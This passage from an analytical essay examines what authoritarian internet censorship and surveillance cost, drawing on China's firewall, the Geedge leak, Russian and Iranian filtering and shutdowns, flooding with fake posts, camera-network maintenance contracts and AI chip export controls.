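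Developers can make blocking more damaging again by putting their proxy servers where legitimate businesses also keep theirs. The censor then has to either leave the proxies alone or cut off the businesses too.

### China's blocking of random-looking traffic

On 6 November 2021, two days before a meeting of the Communist Party's Central Committee, Chinese users reported that several popular tools had stopped working. These tools made their traffic look random, and their defences against probing had kept them working since September 2020. Wu and colleagues investigated by sending random data from rented computers in Beijing to others in the United States and recording which connections failed.

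Researchers found that the new filter exempted connections that looked like ordinary web traffic or readable text and blocked the rest, so it needed no description of circumvention traffic. It examined only the first packet of data in each connection, which took little computing power. In more than 99 percent of tests, it blocked the connection without probing the server first.

To estimate the overblocking, the researchers applied the same rules to 1.7 billion connections on the University of Colorado Boulder's network in the summer of 2022, without blocking any. The rules would have broken about 0.6 percent of them. Few people on an American campus need to evade Chinese censorship, so most of these blocks would probably have been mistakes. Traffic on one campus may differ from traffic in China, but the rules seem accurate. When the researchers sent 442,928 different samples that should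 have triggered blocking through the real firewall, it exempted only one.

China avoided most of this damage much as the censor in the second row of the table did. In a test of 5.5 million foreign addresses, 98 percent were unaffected. The rest belonged mainly to companies that rent servers to anyone, and such servers are convenient for running proxies. Even there, the firewall blocked only about 26 percent of suspicious connections, apparently at random. But after blocking a connection, it cut that user off from that server for up to three minutes, which made the tools frustrating to use.

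On 13 January 2022 the researchers sent developers a small change that made the disguised traffic qualify for an exemption. Three developers had added it by the next day. Wu and colleagues considered it a stopgap that the censor could defeat fairly easily, yet it still worked in February 2023. A second method, in use from October 2022, was harder to detect but could make the traffic about 18 percent larger. The fixes also worked in Iran, where one service went from completely blocked to 850,000 daily users.

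In a later talk with the same title as the study, Wu said this blocking ended on 15 March 2023, so the first countermeasure outlasted the method it was designed to defeat. But in October 2022, shortly before a party congress, the censors had already begun blocking tools that imitated secure web browsing.

The developers' fix cost far less than the filter it defeated. But many users had been without their usual tools for almost ten weeks, including during the party meeting. A government that worries mainly about a few sensitive dates might consider that disruption worth the expense, but a filter that opponents can evade for more than a year falls far short of total control.

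### A firewall for sale

China spent many years developing its firewall, but other governments can now buy much of the technology. On 11 September 2025, about 600 gigabytes of files leaked from the Chinese company Geedge Networks and the state research laboratory where many of its engineers had worked. Fang Binxing, often called the father of the Great Firewall, is Geedge's chief scientist. According to Wu's *Geedge & MESA Leak*, the company has supplied Myanmar, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan, as well as Chinese regions such as Xinjiang.

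Geedge's main product is the Tiangou Secure Gateway, a device that telecoms operators install to inspect and block traffic. In *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road*, Tong and Cai (2025) explain that the customer's staff choose what to block, while Geedge updates the software from China. Customers therefore get features that the company has already tested in China. Geedge also keeps a shared database of VPN and proxy servers, so once one country finds a server, the others can block it almost immediately.

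Justice For Myanmar's *Silk Road of Surveillance* (2025) reports that Geedge's equipment is in 26 data centres belonging to 13 telecoms companies in Myanmar. The software came with a three-year warranty that covered monthly updates. After that, the ministry is expected to buy a support package that includes two engineers in the country. If each engineer cost $150,000 a year, the pair would cost less than one cent a year for each of Myanmar's 33.4 million internet users.

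The equipment surely costs much more than the engineers, but Tong and Cai note that the leak contains little about prices. As with other surveillance exports, several customers share the research costs, and Geedge keeps these down by using other people's free software. Governments can also change suppliers. According to Amnesty International's *Pakistan* (2025), the country installed a filter from the Canadian company Sandvine in 2018 and replaced it in 2023 with one from Geedge that used American and French components.

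*Technical Analysis of the Geedge Networks Firewall Source Code Leak* (Ablove, Walker and colleagues, 2026) reports getting a copy of the gateway running and identifies traces of it in the Great Firewall. The researchers found that the gateway's complexity makes circumvention harder but also makes the code difficult to maintain, according to *Academics find source code overlaps between Geedge and China's Great Firewall* (Cimpanu, 2026). In one case, updating the list of applications made a core part of the system restart. Developers who find a bug in the leaked code may be able to exploit it in every country that bought the gateway, at least until Geedge fixes it. But other governments can study the leaked code too, and may copy it without paying.

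The leak also suggests that outsiders have missed much of what these filters block. *Geedge Cases* (Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues, 2026) checked 6.9 million website names from the files and found about 319,000 censored in at least some of the places tested. Nearly 94 percent of these were missing from the two lists that researchers most often use to measure censorship. Estimates of overblocking based on those lists could therefore be too low.

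### Russia's filter

In 2018, Russia's regulator, Roskomnadzor, tried to block the messaging app Telegram. Telegram kept moving to new IP addresses at Amazon and Google, and Roskomnadzor blocked millions of addresses to try to stop it, disrupting many unrelated services. Telegram kept working, and Russia dropped the ban in 2020.

A 2019 law gave Roskomnadzor a more precise tool by making operators install inspection equipment that the agency controls centrally. In 2021 the agency used this equipment to throttle Twitter, slowing the service down instead of cutting it off. The filter matched Twitter's short address "t.co", so at first it also slowed other sites with those characters in their names, such as microsoft.com. Russia throttled YouTube in 2024.

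Russia plans to spend nearly 60 billion roubles on blocking and filtering internet traffic over the next three years, compared with 32 billion in a plan from two years earlier, according to Meduza's *Russia to double spending on internet traffic blocking and filtering* (2026), which adds that the reason for the increase is unclear. CNews' *На оборудование для блокировок интернета денег не пожалели. Бюджет увеличен вдвое* (2026) mentions rising prices and traffic, which could explain most of the increase. If traffic grew by 20 percent a year and prices rose by 15 percent over the two years, the filtering in the earlier plan would now cost about 53 billion roubles. In that case, the cost of filtering each unit of traffic would have risen by about 30 percent, or 13 percent after inflation.

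The direct cost is also small, at about 20 billion roubles a year, or around 137 roubles ($1.65) per person. This is roughly half a percent of what Russia plans to spend on internal security in 2027. The costs to everyone else are probably much larger.

Many of these come from the campaign against VPNs. VPNLab.io's *Why VPNs in Russia go down by whole subnets* (2026) reports that since August the authorities have been blocking entire ranges of 256 or more addresses at hosting companies, rather than single servers as before. The report comes from a VPN review site and relies partly on an anonymous Telegram channel, so it is weak evidence. If it is right, a proxy can no longer escape a block by moving to the next address, and the censors have become more willing to cut off unrelated servers in the same range.

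The government has also enlisted Russian websites to turn away VPN users. The Straits Times' *Two phones and an app* (2026) describes an interior designer in Moscow who turns on her VPN to use WhatsApp, which Russia blocks. She then turns it off to buy a train ticket because Russian Railways refuses customers who use one. She keeps a second phone for messages from clients. Barring VPN users from ordinary services costs the government almost no money and requires no better filter, but it wastes the time of millions of people. Officials have even considered a government-run VPN, according to Eckel's *Russia Wants To Build a State-Run VPN*.

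Since 2025 the authorities have also frequently shut down mobile internet, usually saying this protects against Ukrainian drones. *Map shows scale of Russia's growing internet crackdown* (Pedler, 2026) reports 80 disruptions in 36 regions between 15 September and 20 October 2026. Some lasted a few hours and others two or three days, though wired connections often kept working. The count comes from Amnezia, a VPN provider with an interest in publicising the problem, but other reports also describe widespread disruption. According to The Irish Times' *‘Nothing works’* (2026), people have gone back to cash and paper maps, and even regional governors and pro-war reporters have complained.

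To limit this damage, the government lets a "white list" of approved sites keep working during mobile shutdowns. But Meduza's *Russia’s Digital Development Ministry tries to crack down on banned sites* (2026) reports that the ministry has found banned content on listed sites, including advertisements for VPNs.

### What a shutdown costs

Iran has gone further than Russia. During protests over petrol prices in November 2019, the government cut off nearly all foreign traffic for about a week but kept much of the domestic network running. In January 2026 it cut off telephones too, as its forces prepared to shoot protesters.

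Estimates of what an internet shutdown costs usually multiply a country's daily GDP by the share of the economy that depends on the internet and by the number of days the shutdown lasts. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution used a similar method in 2016 to estimate that 81 shutdowns around the world had cost $2.4 billion in a year. If Iran's GDP is about $400 billion a year, or $1.1 billion a day, a shutdown costs $33 million a day if 3 percent of GDP depends on the internet, and $110 million if 10 percent does. A 20-day shutdown would then cost between $660 million and $2.2 billion.

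The true figure may fall outside even that wide range. The method can overstate the loss because some sales are only postponed, a working domestic network lets banks and shops carry on, and many businesses would have closed anyway during an uprising. But it also leaves out the losses from investors who stay away afterwards and skilled workers who emigrate, which could last for years.

Still, the range is useful for comparing short and permanent shutdowns. Even $2.2 billion is only about half a percent of Iran's GDP, a loss that rulers who fear being overthrown will readily accept. On the same assumptions, a permanent shutdown would cost 3 to 10 percent of GDP every year. It would also deprive the police of most of the messages and location data they use to find opponents.

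### Permitted sites only

A censor can end the contest with fewer resources by allowing only approved sites. An ordinary filter allows everything that the censor has not identified as harmful, so a new disguise can get through. An approved list blocks random-looking traffic to an unknown server, however good the disguise is.

Drawing up the list need not be expensive. If 200,000 sites applied and each needed five hours of checking a year, 500 full-time staff could do the work, or fewer with AI. The larger cost is the business the list leaves out. If $40 billion of Iran's output depends on the internet, as in the higher estimate, and a permitted list preserves 90 percent of it, the loss is $4 billion a year, or 1 percent of GDP. Small exporters, researchers and new companies would probably lose the most, since officials would approve the big banks first.

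Tainter's argument has some force here. In a more specialised economy, firms depend on a greater variety of foreign suppliers, software and customers, so an allowlist of any given length leaves out more of what they need. But governments can reduce this problem by promoting domestic substitutes. China did so for years, and most Chinese people now shop, pay and talk to one another on Chinese platforms. Russia is trying to do the same, but its people had already come to rely on foreign services.

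Some circumvention would continue under a permitted list. Any approved site that lets strangers post messages or pass on traffic can become a way out, as has begun to happen with Russia's list, so the censor has to keep checking the approved sites. Satellite terminals bypass the national network, though they are expensive and police can search for them. Only a minority of people try to get round censorship now, and far fewer would under a permitted list.

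For most regimes, the most likely outcome is imperfect filtering in ordinary times, rather than endless escalation or a permanent list of permitted sites. When they feel threatened, they can switch to such a list or a shutdown, as Russia already does on its mobile networks. This costs much less than permanent isolation. It may be enough for a regime to survive, but it leaves opponents free to communicate between crises.

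### If both sides work faster

AI has already made some disguises ineffective. Chinese users once avoided censorship by turning a banned text into an image and flipping it upside down, so human moderators had to look at it. Software can now read such images, according to The Insider's *AI in an iron grip*. Better models may also recognise disguised traffic with fewer mistakes, which would make stricter filtering practical. The state has the advantage here because it can train its models on the whole country's traffic.

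Circumvention developers can use AI to write software, find bugs in leaked filter code and quickly test many ways to disguise traffic. They need only one that works, and millions of users can then copy it at almost no cost.

How much this helps them depends on timing. In China, the tools that resisted probing worked for about 420 days before the new filter blocked them, and finding a fix took almost 70 days. The table assumes that users need another ten days to install each fix and that AI makes engineers ten times faster.

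| | Days before the censor blocks a tool | Days until users have a fix | Share of the time the tool works |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 420 | 80 | 84% |
| Both sides use AI | 42 | 17 | 71% |
| Only the censor uses AI | 42 | 80 | 34% |
| Only the developers use AI | 420 | 17 | 96% |

When both sides speed up equally, the censor gains, because users still take ten days to install each update. The censor has delays of its own, such as checking new rules for overblocking and installing them in dozens of data centres, and these could cancel the advantage. The figures also come from a single round of the contest in one country.

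AI probably helps censors somewhat more than it helps people trying to evade them, mainly by reducing overblocking. It makes much less difference once a regime allows only approved sites, because a better model cannot recover the trade lost by blocking all the others.

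## Partial control through friction, flooding and selective repression

Few regimes limit their people to approved sites all year round. China has let a minority of users get past its firewall for years. Roberts (2018) argues in *Censored* that censorship may be very effective even when people can easily evade it. Such porous control makes forbidden information or action inconvenient for most people, but not impossible.

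### Why a small obstacle is enough

Roberts divides censorship into fear, friction and flooding. Fear means threatening to punish people who spread or read forbidden material. Friction makes the material slower, more expensive or harder to reach, for example by blocking a site that people can still open through a VPN. Flooding means publishing a lot of other material to distract or confuse people. In Asia Experts Forum's *Molly Roberts on Censored* (2020), Roberts explains that the Chinese government aims its threats particularly at journalists and prominent social media users. Frightening everyone else would take far more police, and people would learn that there was something worth hiding.

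Friction takes the censor little effort because most people have only a weak interest in forbidden news. Suppose it takes half an hour to find and install a VPN, and that of a million internet users, 600,000 have no interest in blocked news, 350,000 would spend five minutes to get it, and 50,000 would spend an hour or more. Only the 50,000 get through, and the censor does not have to identify or punish anyone.

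William Hobbs and Roberts used tweets tagged with a location to estimate the effect of the real firewall. On a given day in 2014, about 0.026 percent of mainland internet users posted on Twitter, which China blocks, compared with 1.7 percent in Hong Kong, which is outside the firewall. Some of that gap probably reflects the popularity of Weibo, a Chinese rival, on the mainland.

Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested the effect of removing this friction. In November 2015 they recruited 1,807 students at two Beijing universities. They set aside 331 who already used a circumvention tool and gave a random two-thirds of the rest a free 18-month subscription to one of the best such tools, which normally cost $25 a month. Only 55 percent of students given just the subscription activated it, whereas 86 percent of students who won a free video-streaming account activated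 it within a week. Students who received only the tool spent almost no time on foreign news sites.

Other students got encouragement as well as the tool. Two months of newsletters about foreign news sites had little effect. Four quizzes followed, each paying $2.50 for an answer students could find on the front page of the New York Times's Chinese edition. After the payments stopped, these students still read the site for 3.4 minutes a week more than those with the tool alone. About 23 percent of them paid to renew their access at the end. They became more sceptical of the government and more likely to plan on studying abroad, but no more likely to plan to protest.

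Chen and Yang conclude that censorship works in large part because demand for uncensored information is low. They consider fear unlikely to be the main reason for the low demand, since so small a payment would hardly overcome a serious fear. The students also knew that the tool logged their activity, and more than 60 percent of both men and women still used it to look at pornography. But students willing to risk embarrassment may still have feared political trouble, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. The experiment also left out the keenest readers, who already had a tool and made up 22 percent of the students at the more prestigious university.

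News spread little beyond the students who read it. If a student read foreign news and knew about a censored event, a roommate was only 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about it. In Chen and Yang's simulation, censorship therefore survives even if many more students get free access, but it fails if every student gets both the access and the encouragement.

### Deleting plans and leaving complaints

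Censors inside China's firewall also leave gaps, because they remove posts selectively. King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism But Silences Collective Expression*, downloaded millions of posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media services before censors could reach them, then checked which ones disappeared. Harsh criticism of leaders and policies did not make a post more likely to be removed, but a connection with protests or other gatherings did, even if the post supported the government.

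That study could not include posts that software had held back before publication. So for *Reverse-engineering Censorship in China*, King, Pan and Roberts (2014) opened accounts on 100 sites and submitted 1,200 posts of their own, assigning topics and opinions to accounts at random. Writing about a collective event instead of some other news raised the chance of censorship by about 20 to 40 percentage points. Whether a post attacked or supported the government made no clear difference. One of the "collective events" was a new album by Ai Weiwei, an artist who had organised people before, though the album itself was not a gathering.

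The researchers also set up a social media site, closed to the public, to ask a software company's support staff how to censor it. The staff recommended two or three censors for every 50,000 users. *Reverse Engineering Chinese Censorship* (King 2014) estimated the national total at about 200,000 workers in companies and government. If each earned the $7,560 a year assumed earlier for content reviewers, they would cost $1.5 billion a year, less than 1 percent of what China officially spent on internal security in 2022.

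Selective censorship takes little effort partly because censors don't have to judge each post separately. They notice a burst of posts about an event, decide whether it could lead to protests, and delete them all. Many of the deleted posts will be harmless, but losing a post angers people much less than going to prison.

Selective repression applies the same idea to people. Suppose 10,000 residents complain about a chemical plant and 20 of them try to organise a march. Detaining the 20 takes a few cells and leaves the others without organisers, while detaining all 10,000 would take a large prison and turn their families against the government. As Xu argued, surveillance helps the police identify the organisers.

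Complaints can also be useful to the ruler. The political scientist Peter Lorentzen argues that China's central government deliberately lets some sensitive information circulate to learn where discontent is building and which local officials are to blame. If inspecting a county for dangerous problems with land seizures costs $1 million, inspecting 100 counties costs $100 million. Using open complaints to narrow the list to 20 counties reduces that to $20 million. But too much criticism would show discontented people how many others agree with them, so Lorentzen expects the government to allow less of it when social tension is high.

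Other scholars think King and colleagues overstated the authorities' tolerance of criticism. Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019), in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, point out that the authorities sometimes ask the public to comment on policy, so they may have invited some of the criticism that survived. *Dilemma of Criticism* cites research by Tai finding that the party tends to ban news that directly threatens its legitimacy. King and colleagues' data are also more than a decade old, and the private joke about immortality that apparently vanished on WeChat in 2025 had nothing to do with a gathering. The distinction between complaining and organising probably still matters, but there seems to be less room to complain about the top leader than in 2013.

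### From hired hands to machines

The best evidence on flooding comes from the leaked emails of the propaganda office in Zhanggong, a district in Jiangxi province. King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, extracted 43,757 posts that officials had written while posing as ordinary people. More than 200 government offices had produced nearly all of the posts, apparently as part of their staff's normal duties. About 80 percent of the posts were cheerleading, such as praise for revolutionary martyrs, and a random sample of 200 contained no arguments. These findings differ from the popular belief that the state paid such writers 50 cents a post to argue with critics.

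The posts came in bursts, often when officials feared unrest. On the day of deadly riots in Shanshan, in Xinjiang, the Zhanggong office reported by 8 p.m. that it had created hundreds of posts on topics such as local economic development. King and colleagues infer that the aim was to change the subject, but they could not measure whether it worked.

They estimate that officials across China wrote 448 million such posts in 2013. They extrapolated this figure from one district, Zhanggong, and part of it comes from mixing two different counts of Jiangxi's internet users. Multiplying Zhanggong's rate directly by China's 618 million users gives about 328 million posts. They also estimate that such posts make up one in 178 posts on commercial sites, but that ratio seems to include posts on government sites. By their own figures, it should be about one in 380.

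Writing 448 million posts at two minutes each would occupy about 7,500 full-time workers. At the price assumed earlier for fake messages, a language model could write them all for about $67,000. But flooding was already cheap, and the supply of text was probably never the main limit. Readers have limited attention, and they might stop trusting the platform and go elsewhere if a large share of its posts were fake.

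AI may matter more for choosing whom to flood. In August 2025 the New York Times reported on 399 leaked pages from GoLaxy, a Beijing company that a research institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences founded in 2010. The pages describe a "Smart Propaganda System", or GoPro, which according to Lawfare collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles and generates fake personas. Older campaigns aimed at broad groups such as single mothers in Michigan, but GoLaxy makes each persona for a single target, according to The Record. The AI Incident Database's *GoLaxy GoPro* mentions 180,000 Twitter accounts that the company reportedly tracked in 2020. At $1.10 a person, as in the earlier example, a model could read that many people's messages for about $200,000 a year.

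The documents are better evidence of what GoLaxy wanted to sell than of what it achieved. Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived* (2025) says only that the company "apparently" ran campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan to shape opinion and suppress dissent. GoLaxy denies affiliation with any government agency, according to The Wire China's *GoLaxy in the News* (2025), and Defense One (2025) notes that nobody has publicly confirmed direct state control. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (March 2026) describes an extensive database on Taiwan, but this does not show that anyone changed their mind.

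Counts of fake accounts have the same weakness. Ohlberg (2026), in *Outsourcing Influence*, reports but does not vouch for a claim by X's head of product that China controls 5 to 10 million accounts there. Most of this activity also takes place on platforms the party does not run. At home, the party can delete posts and order companies to rank others higher, so it needs convincing personas less.

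### When the obstacles stop working

Friction works because most people don't care very much, and in a crisis they care more. If everyone in the earlier example became willing to spend ten times as long looking for news, the 350,000 who would have given up five minutes would now give up fifty, and 400,000 people would get past the half-hour obstacle instead of 50,000. Something like this happened during the pandemic. In *COVID-19 increased censorship circumvention and access to sensitive topics in China*, Chang, Hobbs and Roberts (2022) found that more people evaded the firewall and read about sensitive subjects.

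Sudden censorship can also cause a rush to VPNs. On 29 September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong, China blocked Instagram, which millions of mainlanders used. In Hobbs and Roberts's sample of posts tagged with places in mainland China, the number of people posting each day fell from 6,368 to 3,376, so about 53 percent kept posting, which now required a VPN. One VPN app rose overnight from 1,229th to sixth place among iPhone downloads. Hobbs and Roberts estimate that 8 to 16 million people crossed the firewall to keep using Instagram.

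The VPN also gave users access to other blocked sites. New Twitter accounts from the mainland rose to about six times the usual number, and blocked pages on Chinese-language Wikipedia, including some on the 1989 crackdown, gained about 160,000 views. Most of the new Twitter users came for pop stars, but within days some were discussing Hong Kong. When the dissident Liu Xiaobo died in 2017, about three times as many users who had joined during the surge tweeted about it as would be expected from normal sign-ups. Since six times as many people had joined, they were less political on average than those who joined at other times.

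The Open Technology Fund points out that these people could have installed a VPN at any time before the block. Chen and Yang's students did not want foreign news enough to use a free tool, whereas Instagram's users looked for one because they had lost a service they used every day. Hobbs and Roberts expect this effect when a block is sudden, the service is hard to replace and the risk of punishment is low. China slowed Google down for years before blocking it, which gave people time to move away from it gradually. Russia has acted more quickly, and a Russian who installs a VPN to keep using WhatsApp can also use it to read banned news.

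Selective repression fails when people can act on a shared grievance without an organiser. Suppose each of 1,000 workers would strike if they were sure that 300 others would too. While they complain only to friends, nobody strikes. If the factory stops everyone's wages on the same day and they all meet at the gate, each can see how many others are angry, and the police have no ringleader to arrest. China's lockdowns put millions of people in that position in 2022. Censors could delete posts about the protests but could not hide the lockdowns from the people living under them.

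Shutting down the network at that point may not help. The political scientist Navid Hassanpour has argued that a sudden shutdown can spread a protest, because people go outside to find out what is happening.

### Too expensive or unnecessary

Regimes with porous control may want total control but find it too damaging to impose, or they may not need it. China's treatment of VPNs fits both explanations. Chen and Yang report that the government cut off some of the cheaper services during the annual meeting of the People's Congress and then let them recover. The government could evidently have blocked more of these services all year, and Chen and Yang presume it held back because many businesses rely on VPNs.

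The Chinese Communist Party seems to leave some gaps in its control because closing them is expensive. It has tightened control when the threat grew or the cost fell. China made VPNs harder to use in the months after it blocked Instagram, and in 2021 it blocked more disguised traffic once it had a filter that did little damage to business. In Xinjiang it spent enough to get close to total control. Cheaper technology will probably lead the party to close more of the gaps.

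A ruler would leave other gaps in control open even if closing them were free, because he learns from what people say. AI that reads private messages could replace some of that information, but the dictator's dilemma would limit how much, since people who fear punishment hide what they think.

If a regime only wants to survive, it matters little that total control becomes more expensive, because the regime can keep ignoring the last 50,000 readers. The greater danger is a crisis in which millions of people get past the obstacles in the same week. The government then has to give way, as China did over covid, or use force, as Iran did in January 2026. A bigger surveillance budget might not have spared either government that choice.

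## Maintaining cameras, chips, models and staff

Part of every surveillance budget goes to maintaining equipment the regime already has. The cost equation for automated surveillance treats this upkeep as a fixed cost, which is reasonable for a central computer. But most of a camera network's upkeep grows with its size, because the network has thousands of parts that break or go out of date separately.

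### From purchase to scrap

Police contracts from Changzhou, a city in eastern China, list these costs item by item. Under the Changzhou police's *2022年常州市主城区（天宁区）视频监控智能化建设工程项目合同* (2023), the police and Tianning district bought 3,229 fixed cameras and 60 vehicle cameras for 30.7 million yuan, or about $4.3 million. The fixed cameras made up only 37 percent of the price. Most of the rest went on poles, cabinets, network switches, trenches, electricity and fibre-optic lines. The buyers pay about 60 percent of the total in interest-free yearly instalments, so the contractor is in effect lending to them.

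The contractor also has to maintain the network for five years, with two staff based at police offices. It must then take down and scrap the equipment on dates it agrees with the police. The buyers seem to expect the equipment to last not much more than five years.

In another district, the Jintan police's *2024年度常州市金坛区道路交通监控设备维护项目* (2024) is a one-year contract to maintain 3,008 traffic-monitoring devices. It provides 598,000 yuan for servicing and up to 1.15 million for replacements and upgrades, while the police pay separately for power and data lines. The contractor's four-person team cleans the lenses every month and moves devices when roadworks get in the way. If a weekly check finds fewer than 96 percent of the devices working, the police deduct 3,000 yuan for each percentage point below that. If only 86 percent worked all year, the deductions would total 1.56 million yuan, almost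 the whole value of the contract.

Cameras can become obsolete while they still work. Most of Jintan's cameras could not reliably read the number plates of electric cars, so the police wanted to upgrade the whole system. Even at 4,813 yuan each, the lowest camera price on the contractor's list, 1.15 million yuan a year would replace only 239 devices, or one in 13. Unless most of the upgrade can be done through software, the network will become outdated faster than the police replace it.

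Software has a limited life too. The Changning district police in Shanghai had to upgrade the computing platform behind their cameras in 2026 because Huawei stopped supporting the old version at the end of 2025. The police could no longer expand it or get security patches. Repairs also create a security risk, since a technician could let an intruder in or leak data. The Jintan contract therefore requires identity checks on technicians and a full record of their work.

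### When upkeep passes the original price

These contracts provide most of the figures for an imaginary city with 10,000 cameras. Excluding vehicle cameras, electricity and fibre, Tianning paid about 7,500 yuan per camera, so at that rate the imaginary city would pay 75 million yuan.

| Yearly cost | Basis | Million yuan |
|---|---|---|
| Servicing | Jintan's 199 yuan per device | 2.0 |
| Power and fibre | Tianning's 1,600 yuan per camera, spread over five years | 3.2 |
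| Replacing cameras | 3,500 yuan each, every seven years | 5.0 |
| Central computers and software | Assumed | 3.0 |
| Control-room staff | Assumed: 50 people at 100,000 yuan | 5.0 |
| **Total** | | **18.2** |

Upkeep passes the original price after about four years, or nearly six if the city employs nobody to watch the screens. Using cameras that last ten years instead of seven delays that point by only about four months. Fifty people can staff about ten seats around the clock, but the total leaves out the officers who respond to alerts in person.

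The central computers are the least certain item. Shanghai's Pudong district police budgeted 5.6 million yuan in 2026 to maintain just the central equipment of one camera system, but Pudong has more than 5 million people. The purchase price is also uncertain because it includes five years of repairs, which makes it too high, but leaves out a central platform, which Changzhou already had. Adding 25 million yuan for a platform would move the crossing point to about five and a half years.

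Servicing, power and replacement costs grow roughly in proportion to the number of cameras. Storage also depends on how long the police keep the video. A camera that records 4 megabits a second produces 43 gigabytes a day, so 10,000 cameras fill 13 million gigabytes in 30 days and three times as much in 90.

Recognition software shows a similar pattern in Beihai, a city in southern China. The Beihai police's *北海平安城市三期2026—2028年运维服务项目* expands one system from 3,122 camera feeds to 9,322, partly to meet the regional police department's performance targets. The system's capacity rises from 7.7 million images a day to 24.5 million. That is only about 7 percent more per feed, so there is little sign here of the rising unit costs that Tainter's argument depends on.

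Upkeep can still stop a network from growing. A city that spends 20 million yuan a year on cameras can buy about 2,700 in the first year. If each camera needs 1,820 yuan of upkeep a year, maintenance takes up the whole budget once the city has about 11,000 cameras. After that, the city spends the same amount every year without adding a camera, which looks like diminishing returns even though the cost per camera hasn't changed.

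### Cameras that nobody repairs

Pakistan has some of the best-documented failures. According to *The Role of Safe Cities in Increasing Public Safety* (2023), China lent it $124 million on easy terms in 2011 to buy a Huawei surveillance system for Islamabad, and Huawei later became the main supplier for cities in Punjab province, including Lahore. Such a loan pays for the purchase but not necessarily for repairs. If the loan runs for 20 years and the cameras last seven, the borrower will still be repaying it long after scrapping the cameras.

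In Lahore, about 4,000 of 8,000 cameras were offline in January 2020 because the authorities had not released the money to run them, as Sheikh (2020) reports in *4,000 Safe City Cameras offline due to lack of funds*. In 2022 about 2,500 of 7,678 were not working, including almost all of the 1,000 that could recognise faces, according to Biometric Update's *Pakistan safe city project stalls*. Dawn's *Modern policing project in Punjab losing steam* also describes a shortage of staff at the control centre.

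An official told The Express Tribune for *CCTV systems around Lahore remain blind* that the installer was supposed to handle repairs for five years but for some time did not. The Express Tribune (2023) reported in June that Huawei had agreed to fix the network, with parts due to arrive by cargo ship. Lahore's police therefore depended on a foreign company for parts and on their own government for money. Age alone does not explain the failures, since fewer cameras were out of order in 2022 than in 2020. In Quetta, too, a provincial committee found 600 to 800 dead cameras and blamed gross negligence, according to Dawn's *Major anomalies found in Quetta Safe City Project* (2025).

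Richer places have milder versions of this problem. Baltimore's police found 59 of their 744 cameras out of order in 2019, according to Smart Cities Dive. Sims reports in *Thousands of council CCTV cameras “out of action” due to technical faults* that English councils recorded over 11,000 faults in 2025, or about one for every four cameras. Some cameras may have had several faults, so fewer than a quarter may have failed.

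China's two best-known camera programmes are Skynet, which began in cities, and Sharp Eyes, which extended coverage to villages and linked more cameras together. Local governments do most of the buying, according to ChinaFile's *Budgeting for Surveillance*, and the central government contributed only 3.1 billion yuan to Sharp Eyes between 2015 and 2017. Chik, in *China big brother watching everywhere not quite yet report says*, puts total spending on Sharp Eyes at more than 14 billion yuan over five years. Chik also puts the number of cameras in China at 200 million or more and says the system was still highly fragmented in 2020.

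If the state runs 20 million of those cameras at the costs in the example, upkeep comes to about 36 billion yuan a year, or 2.5 percent of what China officially spent on internal security in 2022. China can afford that, but a county with falling tax revenue may not be able to pay its share. Central government help may also be harder to get, because China's debt interest payments have risen by more than half since 2019, according to MERICS calculations.

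There is much less evidence of neglect in China than in Pakistan. Guangzhou Maritime University (2025) evaluated a police camera and face-recognition project in Dongguan for the local finance bureau and gave it 84 points, a "good" rating, while criticising weak supervision and cost control. But Dongguan, Changzhou and Shanghai are all fairly rich. And only police forces with money for repairs issue maintenance tenders, so cameras could be failing in indebted counties with little public record of it.

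### Chips and export controls

Most of an ordinary camera network doesn't need advanced chips. Sony leads the world market for image sensors, but Chinese firms make many of the sensors in security cameras. The processors in Tianning's cameras perform 1 to 4 trillion operations a second, which is enough to pick out faces and vehicles. Chinese factories can make chips like these.

Large language models need far more powerful chips. Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip, performs about 2,000 trillion operations a second. Nvidia designs it in the United States, and TSMC manufactures it in Taiwan with machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Pressure on a few companies in a few countries can therefore restrict the supply.

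The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies have been able to rent them in other countries. On 16 November 2026, the US issued a rule against this, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Overseas data centres that serve companies from countries such as China, Russia and Iran must now identify who uses their chips. Exporters also need licences to sell advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and have 90 days to obtain licences for pending sales (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026).

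Smuggling has weakened US export controls on advanced chips. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed. Nobody outside the trade knows how many advanced chips have reached China, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Chip Smuggling Suspicions Spur Call for Tighter US Export Controls*.

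China has also replaced many foreign chips with its own. *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026) reports that Chinese companies supplied 41 percent of the country's market for AI servers in 2025, while Nvidia's share fell from about 95 percent in 2022 to 55 percent. It is a trade-site article and gives little detail on its figures. Chinese firms have stockpiled foreign chips, but a stockpile only delays a shortage. If a state runs 10,000 chips that last five years, it needs 2,000 replacements a year, and a reserve of 4,000 lasts two years.

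Surveillance may need too few chips for export controls to prevent it. On the earlier assumptions, reading every private message in China would take about 49 million tokens a second. If one chip can process 5,000 tokens a second, this would require about 10,000 chips. At $30,000 each, they would cost $300 million, or 2.5 percent of the value of Megaspeed's reported deals. A smaller model would need fewer or older chips, though it would probably make more mistakes and so create more work for the police. Analysing video from millions of cameras and training a leading model both take much more computing power, so export controls probably limit those uses more.

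### Models that anyone can download

Access to models is a much weaker limit than access to chips. Sebastian Raschka calculated in December 2026 that the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed ones, which users can reach only through the developer's servers. Epoch AI (2026) puts the average gap since January at four months. An older comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of 8 to 10 months on private tests, whose answers developers cannot use to train their models. Even that delay would matter little to a police force sorting messages.

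A government that downloads a model can keep it forever, and no supplier can switch it off. But the state still has to retrain or replace the model as people change their behaviour. That takes chips, new training examples and staff who can test whether the new version works.

### If machines did the repairs

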